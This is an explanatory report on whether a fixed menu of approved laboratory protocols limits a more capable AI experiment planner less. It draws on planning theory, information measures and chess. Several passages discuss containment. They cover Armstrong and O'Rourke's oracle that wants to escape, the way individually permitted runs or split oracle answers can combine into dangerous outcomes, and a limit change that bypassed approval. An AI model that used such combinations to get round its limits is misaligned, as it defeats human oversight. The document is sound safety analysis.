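# Whether a fixed experiment menu constrains a more capable planner less

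## What a fixed experiment menu is and what the two sides claim

A fixed experiment menu is a list of laboratory procedures that people have approved in advance for an AI system to choose from. The system picks a procedure and settings within the permitted range, then gets the result back. It can do nothing else in the laboratory, so it cannot write a new procedure, exceed a permitted setting or take over the equipment. The menu is one proposal for letting AI systems do science safely, and there are two opposed views on whether it would keep working as the systems get better at planning.

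In this report, a protocol is an approved procedure on the menu (or catalog). A run is one execution of a protocol at chosen settings. The budget is the number of runs, the time and the material available for a campaign of experiments. The planner chooses the runs, and may be a person, a search algorithm or an AI model.

A menu is appealing because people can inspect it. A group of chemists can read fifty protocols, consider what each one does at its most extreme setting, and remove any that worry them, whereas nobody can list everything a capable system might try with unrestricted use of a laboratory. The AI system can still help decide which experiment to do next, but it has no open-ended means of acting on the world. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, similarly argue that software that runs only listed procedures behind hardware interlocks may deserve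 more trust than a seemingly less consequential agent with unrestricted network access. A menu also gives designers a place to record the tacit safety knowledge of laboratory staff. Conventional safety rules assume that a person is present and will notice trouble, and *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for automated laboratories, argues that designers must build that tacit knowledge into the system itself once an AI system makes the decisions.

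*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different route to safe AI science. It treats agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions open to a system. The proposed "Scientist AI" would have no goals and very few affordances. It would estimate the probabilities of various answers and suggest informative experiments for humans to perform. A fixed menu restricts the planner's affordances but leaves its intelligence and goals unchanged. The paper also allows for this kind of restriction in the case of a narrow agent that can only operate a drug-discovery apparatus.

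*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the more recent version of the proposal, puts any agency the system needs into separate, auditable code. A guardrail withholds an answer when the predicted harm from releasing it passes a threshold. The paper's safety argument covers goals that might arise inside the predictor, but not misuse or honest error. A laboratory could well let code built around such a predictor choose from a menu, but it would still need to know how much the menu restricts a planner that predicts well.

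### Menus in today's automated laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, machines run it, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab at Berkeley, where robots mix powders, bake them and scan them with X-rays through the night. The A-Lab works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, while people set the direction of its research. In some laboratories, language models now choose the experiments, as OpenAI's GPT-5 did in a campaign with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks.

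The software that selects experiments is usually separate from the software that moves the hardware. Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026) insist on this separation in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, because a good result may depend as much on the instruments and control code as on the planner. A menu can be part of the interface between the two kinds of software.

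*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) defines an instrument call as a role (the capability the planner requests), an operation (Set, Execute or Read) and a set of validated parameters with their units. *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar working system. The planner chooses a named command from a catalog and supplies values. The software checks that the command exists, that no input is missing, and that every value has the right type and falls in the allowed range. The planner cannot rewrite device code during an experiment, and a new command enters the catalog only after review.

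*LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) goes further, with a design that nobody has yet implemented. Each instrument publishes a signed card listing what it can do. The card for an X-ray diffractometer, for instance, restricts the starting angle to between 5 and 120 degrees, caps power at 2.2 kilowatts and names the shutter and door interlocks. Operations in the two most hazardous of four classes need a token signed by a human operator, which is valid only for that exact task and its settings.

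Unlike a menu of whole protocols, these systems let the planner build its own protocols from small commands. PUDA's commands, for example, move to a position, dispense a volume or take a measurement. A rule that the AI can use only approved commands may therefore be loose or tight, depending on how much of the procedure each command contains. On the menus this report considers, each item is a whole procedure that people have approved.

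The closest real case is in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026). Chemists prepared a plate of 28 small wells to see which produced the most of a certain dye. Twenty-four wells tested six oxidant systems at four strengths each, and the other four were controls. An AI agent then decided which well to inject into a measuring instrument next. The agent had drafted the objective, the measuring method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the list of wells, and the researcher had approved them. Within those limits, the agent ran a closed loop, choosing the order and the repeats and interpreting the data without asking permission each time.

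Over 465 tool calls, the software refused or deferred 12 requests, including an attempt to inject a sample before the researcher had switched the agent on. No submission used an unapproved method. The weak point was the procedure for changing limits. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher raised the limit from 20 injections to 30 so that every well could be measured. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record and bypassed the approval step.

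### A running example

For example, a menu of 50 protocols with 10 permitted settings each offers 50 × 10 = 500 distinct runs. If the budget is 100 runs and each run uses 20 microlitres of material, less than half a drop of water, the whole campaign uses 100 × 20 = 2,000 microlitres, or 2 millilitres.

A planner that may repeat runs has 500 options at each of 100 steps, which makes 500¹⁰⁰, or about 10²⁷⁰, possible sequences. This kind of growth is familiar in laboratory automation. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an estimate that trying every option takes hours for a procedure with one injection and up to 10⁴⁷ years for one with 32.

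| | Who decides | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | The menu's authors | 50 protocols |
| Settings | The menu's authors | 10 for each protocol |
| Number and rate of runs | Whoever sets the budget, and the equipment | 100 runs, at the laboratory's pace |
| Materials | The menu's authors and whoever sets the budget | 20 microlitres a run, 2 millilitres in all |
| Choice and order of runs | The planner | About 10²⁷⁰ sequences |
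| Interpretation of results | The planner, with whatever checking people do | No limit on the menu applies |
| Use of results | The planner and the people who read its conclusions | No limit on the menu applies |

The last two rows are easy to overlook. In 2023 the A-Lab's researchers reported that it had made dozens of new materials. Sisson recounts that a correction followed after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. A list of approved procedures would not have prevented this, because the dispute was about what the measurements meant.

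### The two views

Zhu and Cai distinguish several ways an AI system can improve. It may choose better actions through the same interface, which they call policy competence, or gain access to more tools and devices, which they call action coverage. Under a fixed menu, coverage stays the same, and the two sides disagree about whether the menu constrains the system less as its competence rises.

To state the disagreement exactly, some measure of what the planner achieves is necessary. Influence here means the difference that a planner's choices make to the world, whether through physical products or through what people learn and then do. The second channel is real even for a system with no hands. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that an AI system shut inside a single computer can still affect the world through the people who talk to it. Write I(π) for the influence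 of a planner π working with menu M and budget B. The ceiling is the most that any planner could achieve with them, and a planner's headroom is its distance from the ceiling:

C(M, B) = max I(π), taken over all possible planners

headroom(π) = C(M, B) − I(π)

The weakening view is that a fixed menu constrains a better planner less. Suppose a planner has 100 runs and 500 possibilities to choose from. A poor planner uses many of its runs on experiments that teach it little. A better one predicts roughly what each run will show, concentrates on the runs whose outcomes it is least sure of, changes course after a surprise, and uses what one run made or revealed to get more from the next. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes the general point that a more intelligent agent has a richer set of concepts and so can make "finer and better targeted action choices".

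The strongest argument that a fixed menu constrains a more capable planner less concerns approval. The people who wrote the menu approved 500 runs, but they did not approve the 10²⁷⁰ possible sequences of those runs and could not have read them all. Zhu and Cai observe that a series of individually permitted calls can add up to an impermissible outcome. Zhu and colleagues address the same problem in hardware, where the software guarding each instrument cannot detect a hazard that arises between two instruments, so they assign that task to a separate coordinator. If approving each run does not amount to approving every sequence, a menu may have seemed safe partly because the planners at the time were too weak to find the bad combinations.

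The ceiling view is based on limits that no plan can change. The campaign uses 2 millilitres in all 10²⁷⁰ sequences. A day's incubation takes a day regardless of the planner, and a protocol that only measures how a sample absorbs light cannot build a molecule. Good prediction reduces the number of runs needed, but a prediction about something nobody has measured stays uncertain until a run tests it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* illustrates its definition of affordances with the extreme case of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but still cannot act on the world. A menu leaves the planner some affordances, so on the ceiling view it limits the planner in the same way but to a lesser degree.

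Proponents of this view can accept that more capable planners get better results. They claim that the improvement is limited, because a planner close to the ceiling has almost nothing left to gain from more intelligence. Since the ceiling is the maximum over all planners, the menu's designers do not have to forecast how capable the next planner will be.

The dye experiment gives some support to each side. Liu and colleagues replayed the archived measurements to the same agent under different injection limits, and the agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection. Random order would take 14.5 on average. This fits the weakening view on a small scale, though the result comes from one plate and one AI model, and random order is easy to beat. But no ordering could have found a higher yield than the plate contained, and with a limit of 28 injections, any planner that measured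 every well once would have found the best one, regardless of skill.

### Three meanings of "constrains less"

Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "constrains less", which can mean three different things.

*Absolute gain.* The better planner has more influence than the weaker one, measured in whatever units matter: grams of product, lives saved, harm done.

*Closeness to the ceiling.* The better planner achieves a larger share of what the menu and budget make possible.

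*Surprise.* The better planner does more that the menu's authors did not foresee when they approved the list.

With the menu and budget fixed, any influence a planner gains brings it closer to the ceiling, but a large change in one measure can accompany a small change in the other. Suppose the ceiling is 10 units and a new planner achieves 9 where the old one achieved 4. It has gone from 40% of the ceiling to 90%, but if a unit is only a slightly brighter dye, the gain is no cause for concern. If the ceiling is instead 10 million units and the new planner achieves 400 where the old one achieved 4, its influence has grown a hundredfold even though it has reached only 0.004% of the ceiling.

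Surprise can vary independently of both. A planner might reach the same 4 units as its predecessor through a combination of protocols nobody had considered. It might also do far better without surprising anyone, as the agent in the dye experiment did by reaching the chemists' goal sooner.

Supporting the weakening view requires evidence that a more capable planner's added influence either is large enough in absolute terms to matter or takes forms that the approval never covered. Evidence that better planners get closer to the maximum influence the menu allows is not enough, because a planner that reaches 99% of a trivial maximum still has only trivial influence.

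The ceiling view can fully concede that a more capable planner gets closer to the ceiling. It needs the ceiling to be low in absolute terms, and whether it is low depends heavily on how influence is measured. A two-millilitre limit firmly restricts the physical product but not what a reader might do with a discovery. A ceiling that counts such effects may be high and is certainly hard to calculate. Whether a planner could still surprise the authors depends on how they arrived at their ceiling. A limit that follows from the quantity of material or the length of a run also holds for combinations that nobody thought of. If the authors instead imagined what a planner might do with the list and found nothing alarming, they have estimated what planners like themselves would achieve, and a stronger planner may exceed it.

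## The ceiling a menu sets for every planner

A menu and a budget always set some ceiling, and the proof takes only a few lines. It treats the planner's situation as a decision process, the standard mathematical model of making a series of choices whose results are uncertain. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, set out the parts of such a process in general terms. In a laboratory they are:

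- states *s*: everything that affects what happens next, such as the contents of each well, the reagents left and the condition of the instruments
- actions *a*: the permitted runs, of which the running example has 500
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a): the chance that run *a* turns state *s* into state *s′*
- a reward R(s, a): the influence gained by carrying out run *a* in state *s*
- a horizon *T*: the number of runs in the budget

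The menu, the budget and nature fix all of these. The planner contributes only a policy, meaning a rule for picking the next run. Let vₙ(s) be the highest average total reward that any policy can collect from state *s* with *n* runs left. With no runs left, it is zero. Otherwise:

vₙ(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · vₙ₋₁(s′) }, summing over every possible next state s′

The calculation works backwards from the last run. For example, suppose a toy menu has two protocols. "Make" yields 5 milligrams of product if the instrument is calibrated and 2 milligrams if not. "Calibrate" yields no product and succeeds 80% of the time. The instrument starts uncalibrated, and the planner has three runs.

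With one run left, the best choice is Make, which yields 2 milligrams if the instrument is uncalibrated and 5 if it is calibrated. With two runs left and an uncalibrated instrument, making twice yields 4 milligrams, while calibrating first yields an average of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4. With all three runs left, making first yields an average of 2 + 4.4 = 6.4 milligrams, and calibrating first yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4.4 = 8.88.

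A planner that always chooses Make gets 6 milligrams. No planner can average more than 8.88, however intelligent it is, because that is the maximum over all possible policies. A calibration protocol that never failed would raise this ceiling to 10 milligrams, and adding a fourth run instead would raise it to about 13.8.

Real planners see measurements, not the full state of the laboratory. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) covers this case by letting a policy depend on the whole history of observations. It defines the optimal value as the maximum over all such policies, so the same argument applies.

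The ceiling limits the average, but a single campaign can beat it by luck. In the toy example, a campaign whose first calibration works can yield 10 milligrams. Designers who worry about one rare, harmful result also need a limit on the largest possible outcome.

Researchers calculating a ceiling for every planner also have to base it on the chemistry as it really is, including the parts they don't know. Suppose that one of the 500 settings yields 10 milligrams, the rest yield nothing, and the budget is a single run. Researchers who consider every setting equally likely would calculate that any plan yields an average of 10 ÷ 500 = 0.02 milligrams. But a planner that had worked out the right setting from published chemistry would get 10 milligrams, 500 times as much. The 0.02 figure is a ceiling only for planners that know as little as the researchers.

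### Why the proof does not settle the dispute

The proof shows that a ceiling exists but doesn't give its height, which can be very hard to compute exactly. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that when the planner can see the full state, the time needed to compute the best policy grows only moderately with the number of states. When part of the state is hidden, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving it. Even unlimited computation before the campaign would probably not let a planner act optimally with modest computation during it.

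Finding a nearly optimal plan is also hard. Lusena and colleagues measure a plan's shortfall as (optimal value − plan's value) ÷ optimal value, which is its headroom as a share of the ceiling. They prove that, for plans that respond to the whole history of results, no fast algorithm can guarantee a shortfall below any fixed percentage less than 100%, unless P = PSPACE, which they consider unlikely. Very long campaigns are hard for a separate reason. Balaji and colleagues prove that the time needed to find the best first action can grow exponentially with the number of digits in the horizon, even when the planner sees everything. At 100 runs, hidden states are the bigger obstacle.

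These results concern worst cases. As Lusena and colleagues point out, existing algorithms are fast and nearly optimal on many particular problems, and planning with a dye-mixing menu may be one of them. The results also apply to planners as much as to the people who write the menu. If no practical method reliably finds the best plan, today's best planner may fall well short of it, so that planner's record is poor evidence of where the ceiling is. If no planner has yet achieved more than 4 units on a menu, the ceiling might be 5 units or 5 million.

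Authors can instead prove an upper limit, which is easier than finding the best plan. No run in the toy example yields more than 5 milligrams, so three runs cannot yield more than 15. That limit is well above the true ceiling of 8.88, but it takes only one multiplication and holds for any planner, lucky or not.

### Counting choices and counting millilitres

There are two obvious limits of this cheap kind in the running example. One comes from counting the planner's choices. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so choosing one of 500 runs takes log₂ 500, or about 8.97 bits, and a campaign of 100 runs takes:

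log₂(500¹⁰⁰) = 100 × 8.97 ≈ 897 bits

That is about as much information as 112 characters of plain text.

The count of 500¹⁰⁰ covers only plans that fix every run in advance. Plans that respond to results are far more numerous. If each run can have two results, a complete plan must name a run for each of 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 possible situations, which makes 500 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 plans. But any one campaign still carries out only 100 runs, so the limit in bits stays the same. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives the general rule that over T steps, an agent's actions can convey at most T × log₂(number of actions) bits to the world, even if each action depends on everything that has happened so far.

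The other limit is the 2 millilitres of material. The two limits respond to quite different changes in the menu:

| Change to the running example | Bits of choice | Material used by 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 897 | 2 millilitres |
| 20 settings for each protocol | 997 | 2 millilitres |
| Only two permitted runs | 100 | 2 millilitres |
| 10 microlitres for each run | 897 | 1 millilitre |

The limit in bits is loose because it counts the sequences the planner can choose from, about 10²⁷⁰, and doesn't measure whether any of them achieves much. If all 500 runs were slightly different ways of measuring the colour of a liquid, the limit would still be 897 bits.

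The limit on material can be tight, because a campaign that uses 2 millilitres cannot produce 3 (assuming that the figure includes every solvent and reagent). Whether the limit is low enough depends on the substance. Two millilitres of dye is trivial, but the same volume of a living culture could grow into a much larger one if it left the laboratory, so the limit would have to account for growth.

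### Optimization power

Bits appear in several attempts to measure what an agent achieves or could achieve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed one in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a list of possible outcomes and the agent's order of preference among them:

optimization power = log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)

A planner that finds the best of 500 outcomes exerts log₂ 500 ≈ 9 bits of optimization, and one that finds the tenth best exerts log₂(500 ÷ 10) ≈ 5.6 bits. When outcomes are not equally likely by default, the formula uses their probabilities instead of a count.

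One reader replied to the post by asking how the calculation changes if some desirable outcomes are impossible. A menu is meant to make some outcomes impossible, and the formula then gives a ceiling. Suppose 1,000 outcomes are conceivable and the menu rules out the 99 that the planner would most like. The planner can then do no better than its hundredth choice, which scores log₂(1,000 ÷ 100) ≈ 3.3 bits.

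The measure depends only on how outcomes rank, not on how much better one is than another. Moving from the tenth-best outcome to the best always adds 3.3 bits, whether that raises a yield from 90% to 91% or replaces a useless compound with a cure. In an example Yudkowsky uses to make a point about entropy, it takes one bit to set a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed.

Another reader complained that the measure ignores the number of attempts and depends mostly on the size of the problem. The dependence on size is a real difficulty for a menu, because adding 500 useless settings would raise the score for finding the same best result from 9 bits to 10. The score also depends on what the result is compared with. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such proposals, makes this explicit by including a default distribution, which describes what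 would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. A competent chemist might routinely find a result that random choice would rarely reach. Yudkowsky accepts that exact values cannot be obtained for most real problems and presents the measure as an ideal standard.

### Empowerment

Optimization power describes a result. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, introduced, describes what an agent is in a position to do. It treats the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by choosing a sequence of *n* actions, Aⁿ, and the message arrives as whatever its sensors read afterwards, S:

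empowerment = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; S)

Here p(aⁿ) is the probability of choosing each sequence, and the mutual information I is the number of bits the final reading gives about the actions. The maximum is the channel's capacity, which falls if different actions have the same effect or if noise hides their effects. A menu of 500 possible runs that can produce only four distinguishable results carries at most 2 bits per run, compared with about 9 if all 500 results were distinguishable. Performing 100 runs therefore yields at most 200 bits, even if the sensor records every result along the way.

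Empowerment has no term for the agent's skill. *Empowerment — an Introduction* (2013) notes that the choice of actions that achieves the capacity differs from how an empowerment-driven agent behaves. Capability can still affect empowerment through knowledge, since Klyubin and colleagues explain that knowing more about the state of the surroundings may increase the capacity. For example, an agent that knows which way a valve is set can predict what turning it will do.

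The measure can also account for budgets, but a restriction that matters a great deal physically can barely change the number of bits. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines a "feasible" version that counts only the sequences that stay within an agent's starting budget. Suppose that 10 of the 50 protocols use a scarce reagent and the stock is enough for five such runs. About 2⁸⁸¹ sequences use the reagent at most five times. The limit on choice therefore drops by only 2%, from 897 bits to 881, while the volume that those ten protocols can process drops by 95%, from 2 millilitres to 0.1.

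Klyubin and colleagues deliberately count only effects that the agent itself can sense. Making a particular neuron fire adds nothing to a person's empowerment if a neurosurgeon can see it happen but the person never perceives any result. That makes the measure poorly suited to safety, since a leak that no instrument detects would count as zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring effects on the state of the world, but they note that empowerment can also be very large over things that matter to nobody's goals. For example, a menu that can produce any of 500 shades of dye scores 9 bits a run, while a menu of two runs, one of which makes something dangerous, scores 1 bit.

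### An oracle with a short list of answers

The low-bandwidth oracle proposed by Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* is the purest example of the ceiling view. In AI safety, an oracle is a system that can act only by answering questions. A low-bandwidth oracle must choose from a list L of permitted answers, so each answer conveys at most log₂|L| bits, where |L| is the number of answers on the list. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst: the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it wants to escape, and some possible message would persuade people to release it. If that message is not on the list, the oracle's intelligence does not help it.

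The guarantee covers one answer at a time. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possibilities, and their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. But 32 safe first halves and 32 safe second halves combine into 1,024 whole messages, and one of those may be dangerous. The same problem arises when a single oracle answers twice. In the running example, the planner's first choice from the menu already exceeds 5 bits.

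Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is to check and reward each answer before asking for the next, and to build the oracle so that its only goal is the reward for its current answer. It then has no incentive to give half of a dangerous message. This adds a restriction on the system's goals to the one on its answers, and it would make an experimental planner less effective. In the toy example, a planner that optimized only the current run would never calibrate, so it would get 6 milligrams instead of 8.88.

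The number of bits in an answer is also a weak guide to its effects. A one-bit answer, yes or no, can determine whether a million patients get a new drug. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn in particular against questions where giving an answer makes it come true. For example, a forecast that a share will rise can lead investors to buy it, which pushes up the price.

### Noughts and crosses, and chess

A game's legal moves are a fixed menu, and games make it easier to see that such a menu can be exhausted quickly or reward skill for decades. In noughts and crosses, a careful beginner soon reaches the ceiling. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in Arbital's online reference on AI alignment, observes that even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, so more intelligence gives no further advantage.

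Chess offers about 20 legal moves at the start and perhaps 30 or 40 later, far fewer than the 500 runs in the running example. A player who makes 40 moves with 30 options each time uses about 196 bits of choice, compared with 897 for the laboratory campaign. Yet stronger players have kept getting better results from the same legal moves. In Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, describes the rise in computer chess ratings as remarkably close to a straight line for more than 30 years. The best programs of the 1980s therefore played far below the level that the legal moves allow.

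More recent ratings seem to be approaching a ceiling. The Computer Chess Index (2026) tested successive versions of Stockfish, a leading chess program, under fixed conditions. With 144 seconds a game plus a little for each move, the rating rose by 221 points between the versions of November 2016 and September 2020, but by only 135 in the more than five years that followed. Extra thinking time also helps newer versions less. Having 144 seconds instead of 8 raised the 2016 version's rating by 277 points and the January 2026 version's by 112.

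Part of the flattening comes from how strength is measured. Stockfish's developers report that top programs draw nearly all their games against one another from balanced positions, which compresses rating differences. Starting positions that favour one side make the differences visible again. Programs are also still improving. Stockfish 19 (2026) gains up to 44 rating points on its predecessor, and a 44-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 56%.

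The ceiling in chess also depends on the opponent. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as those results suggest, no player can do better than draw against a perfect opponent. Stockfish is so much stronger than humans that its developers consider the gap almost impossible to measure. A laboratory has no opponent, but the value of a planner's choices there also depends on what they are applied to.

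The comparison with chess favors the weakening view in one respect, because the rules of chess are fully known and a program can play as many practice games as its computers allow. Stockfish's developers train it on hundreds of billions of positions. A planner with 100 runs has no perfect simulator of chemistry to practice on. Planners may therefore have as much room to improve within a menu as chess programs once had, but improve more slowly.

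The entry *rich domain* helps show which kind of game a menu resembles. It calls a domain rich if people cannot search all the best strategies and cannot easily use what they know of its workings to set absolute limits on what could happen. Its examples run from least to most rich: noughts and crosses as pure logic, then chess and Go, then noughts and crosses in the real world, presumably because physical players and a physical board can interact in ways the rules do not mention. A 500-run menu easily meets the first condition. It does not meet the second for the quantity of product, which has an absolute limit, but it may well meet it for how people use the results.

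## Choosing each experiment in the light of earlier results

A planner that must choose from a fixed menu can still change its plan after every result, and a more capable planner presumably does this better. On some menus, though, the best possible planner does no better than a simple one, while on others it does about a hundred times better.

### Expected information gain

Bayesian experimental design is the standard theory of choosing experiments for what they are likely to reveal. Suppose a reaction has stopped working because one of three reagents has gone bad, and the menu lets the planner replace one reagent per run. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, describe a loop that would work like this:

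1. *Prior.* The planner gives each explanation a probability, say 50% for reagent A and 25% each for B and C.
2. *Candidate run.* It takes a run from the menu to evaluate, such as replacing A.
3. *Predicted results.* It works out what the run would show under each explanation. Replacing A has a 50% chance of fixing the reaction.
4. *Score.* It calculates how much uncertainty the run would remove on average, and does the same for every other run on the menu.
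5. *Update.* It carries out the run with the highest score and revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule. If replacing A fails, B and C rise to 50% each.
6. *Next choice.* It starts again with the revised probabilities as its prior.

The score in step 4 is the expected information gain. It measures uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1.5 bits for probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%:

expected information gain = H before the run − average H after the run

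Replacing A leaves no uncertainty if it works and 1 bit if it fails, an average of 0.5 bits, so the expected gain is 1 bit. The same calculation for B gives 0.81 bits, so the planner should start with A. Unreliable measurements reduce the expected gain: if the reading were wrong 10% of the time, replacing A would gain only 0.53 bits.

Rainforth and colleagues note that adapting to results usually works better than fixing every run in advance. They also warn that the method is only as good as the model behind the predictions. If the model considers only three reagents as possible faults, scoring experiments with it won't identify a broken heater.

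### One run ahead or the whole campaign

The loop above responds to every result, but it is still greedy, meaning that it always takes the run with the largest immediate expected gain. *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (2021) shows that both greedy choice and plans fixed in advance generally fall short of the best plan. *Adaptive Sensing beyond Non-Adaptive Information Limits* (2026) explains why. The best second run depends on the first run's result, which isn't known in advance, and the first run should be chosen partly for how its result will improve the second choice.

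Greedy choice can perform poorly when a run changes the conditions for the next one. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming* (2016) simulates a vehicle that takes two measurements to locate the source of a contaminant while the wind carries the plume to the right. The greedy vehicle chases the plume after it has moved and incurs a large penalty, which grows with the square of the distance travelled. A vehicle that plans both measurements together starts moving right early. Over 1,000 simulated campaigns, its average reward was 0.15, against 0.07 for the greedy vehicle.

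The advantage of looking ahead can disappear when runs are plentiful. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (2026) found that lookahead gave more accurate results under tight budgets, but choosing one step at a time did equally well under larger ones, where the budget affected only the last few runs. Lookahead also relies on the planner's model at every imagined step, so errors can build up. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) makes a related point about repeated choices between options with unknown success rates. A planner that always takes the best-looking option may settle permanently on a bad one. This is ruinous in an endless campaign, but in a short one, a more careful planner may lose more by spending runs on exploration than it gains by avoiding the occasional mistake.

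Developers can train language models to look ahead when choosing experiments. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a model proposes an experiment, and the training procedure simulates several further experiments the model would choose. The procedure compares the total information from different proposals and reinforces those that yield more.

### One active sample among 1,024

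Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 samples is active and that each is equally likely to be the one. A pooling protocol mixes any samples the planner selects and shows whether the mixture contains the active one. (Assume that the test still works when the active sample is heavily diluted.)

An adaptive planner can test half the samples together, then half of whichever group must contain the active one, and so on. It needs 10 tests, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A fixed plan also needs only 10. Each sample gets a different ten-digit binary number from 0 to 1,023. The first test pools every sample whose first digit is 1, the second pools every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. The ten results, written as 1 for positive and 0 for negative, are the digits of the active sample's number. No planner can guarantee success with nine tests, because nine yes-or-no results have only 512 possible patterns.

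Now suppose the menu offers only single-sample tests. Every order of testing is equally good, and the average number of tests needed to reach the active sample is:

(1 + 2 + … + 1,024) ÷ 1,024 = 512.5

The first single-sample test yields about 0.011 bits, roughly a ninetieth as much as a test of half the samples. With 100 runs, every planner finds the active sample about 10% of the time. A planner with good reason to suspect particular samples would do better, but only because it started with a better prior.

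The result can fall anywhere between these extremes, depending on the settings the menu permits. If pools may contain at most 32 samples, a planner can test groups of 32 until one is positive and then halve that group five times, which takes about 21 tests on average. The limit on pool size affects the result far more than any planner does.

### A hidden path through a tree

Responding to results matters much more when each result determines which question is worth asking next. Suppose we want to find a path that turns left or right at each of ten junctions in a branching tree. Testing a junction shows which way the path would turn there. The tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 junctions.

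An adaptive planner tests the top junction, then the junction that result leads to, and so on, so it needs ten tests to trace the path. A plan fixed in advance has to test all 1,023 junctions to be sure of tracing the path, because the path might pass through any of them. With 100 tests, the best fixed plan would trace the whole path about 9% of the time.

*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) gives a similar example in which the unknown is a threshold. In laboratory terms, suppose a planner wants to find the lowest of 1,023 doses that has an effect. Repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range takes ten tests, while a fixed plan must test every dose to be sure of the answer.

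These examples require little planning skill, so they support the weakening view less than they seem to. The top junction yields 1 bit, while each junction on the next level yields only half a bit because the path reaches it half the time. A greedy planner therefore finds the best plan without looking ahead, and gets the same hundredfold saving over a fixed plan as a superintelligent planner would.

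### When returns diminish

Golovin and Krause proved that greedy planners do well on a whole class of problems. Let Δ(e | ψ) be the average value that run *e* would add, given the results ψ so far. The class has two conditions. A run never has a negative expected value, and the expected value of a given run never rises as more results come in:

Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′) whenever ψ′ contains all the results in ψ

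The second condition is adaptive submodularity, a version of diminishing returns for plans that respond to results. One of Golovin and Krause's examples is placing sensors that may fail. A new sensor adds less coverage when working sensors already cover the area around it.

Under these conditions, a greedy planner with *k* runs achieves at least a fixed share of what the best adaptive planner achieves with *k* runs:

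greedy value ≥ (1 − 1/e) × best value ≈ 0.63 × best value

Here e is about 2.718. The proof uses diminishing returns. If the best plan could still add G with *k* runs, then some run available now would add at least G/*k*. The greedy planner takes a run at least that good, so it closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap each time. With *k* = 100, at most 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original gap is left after 100 runs.

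So no planner with the same world model, however intelligent, can achieve more than about 1.58 times (1/0.63) what the greedy planner achieves. A greedy planner given 200 runs achieves at least 86% of what the best planner achieves with 100. Even a planner whose choices are each worth only half as much as the greedy choice achieves at least 39% of the best value. Golovin and Krause add that, under standard assumptions about computation, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than the greedy planner's 63% on every problem in the class.

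People can also use diminishing returns to estimate, from a simple planner's record, the best value any planner could reach. For plans fixed in advance, the best value from *k* runs cannot exceed the value already achieved plus the *k* largest gains from single extra runs. If a greedy planner has reached 80 units and no further run would add more than 0.05, the best plan of 100 runs cannot exceed 80 + 100 × 0.05 = 85 units. A similar limit holds on average for adaptive plans. In Golovin and Krause's tests on networks of temperature and traffic sensors, this limit was tighter than the general 63% guarantee.

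This is the best mathematical support for the ceiling view, but it applies only to quantities with diminishing returns. Harm may not have them even if knowledge does. If a dangerous procedure requires ten facts, a planner that learns six may cause no harm, while one that learns all ten may cause a great deal.

### What responding to results can add

The adaptivity gap is the value of the best adaptive plan divided by the value of the best plan fixed in advance. *Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Probing* (2016) shows how it arises with a construction. In a small version, a planner has 100 tests to find a working candidate in as many of ten groups as possible. Each group has 100 candidates, and each candidate works with probability 10%.

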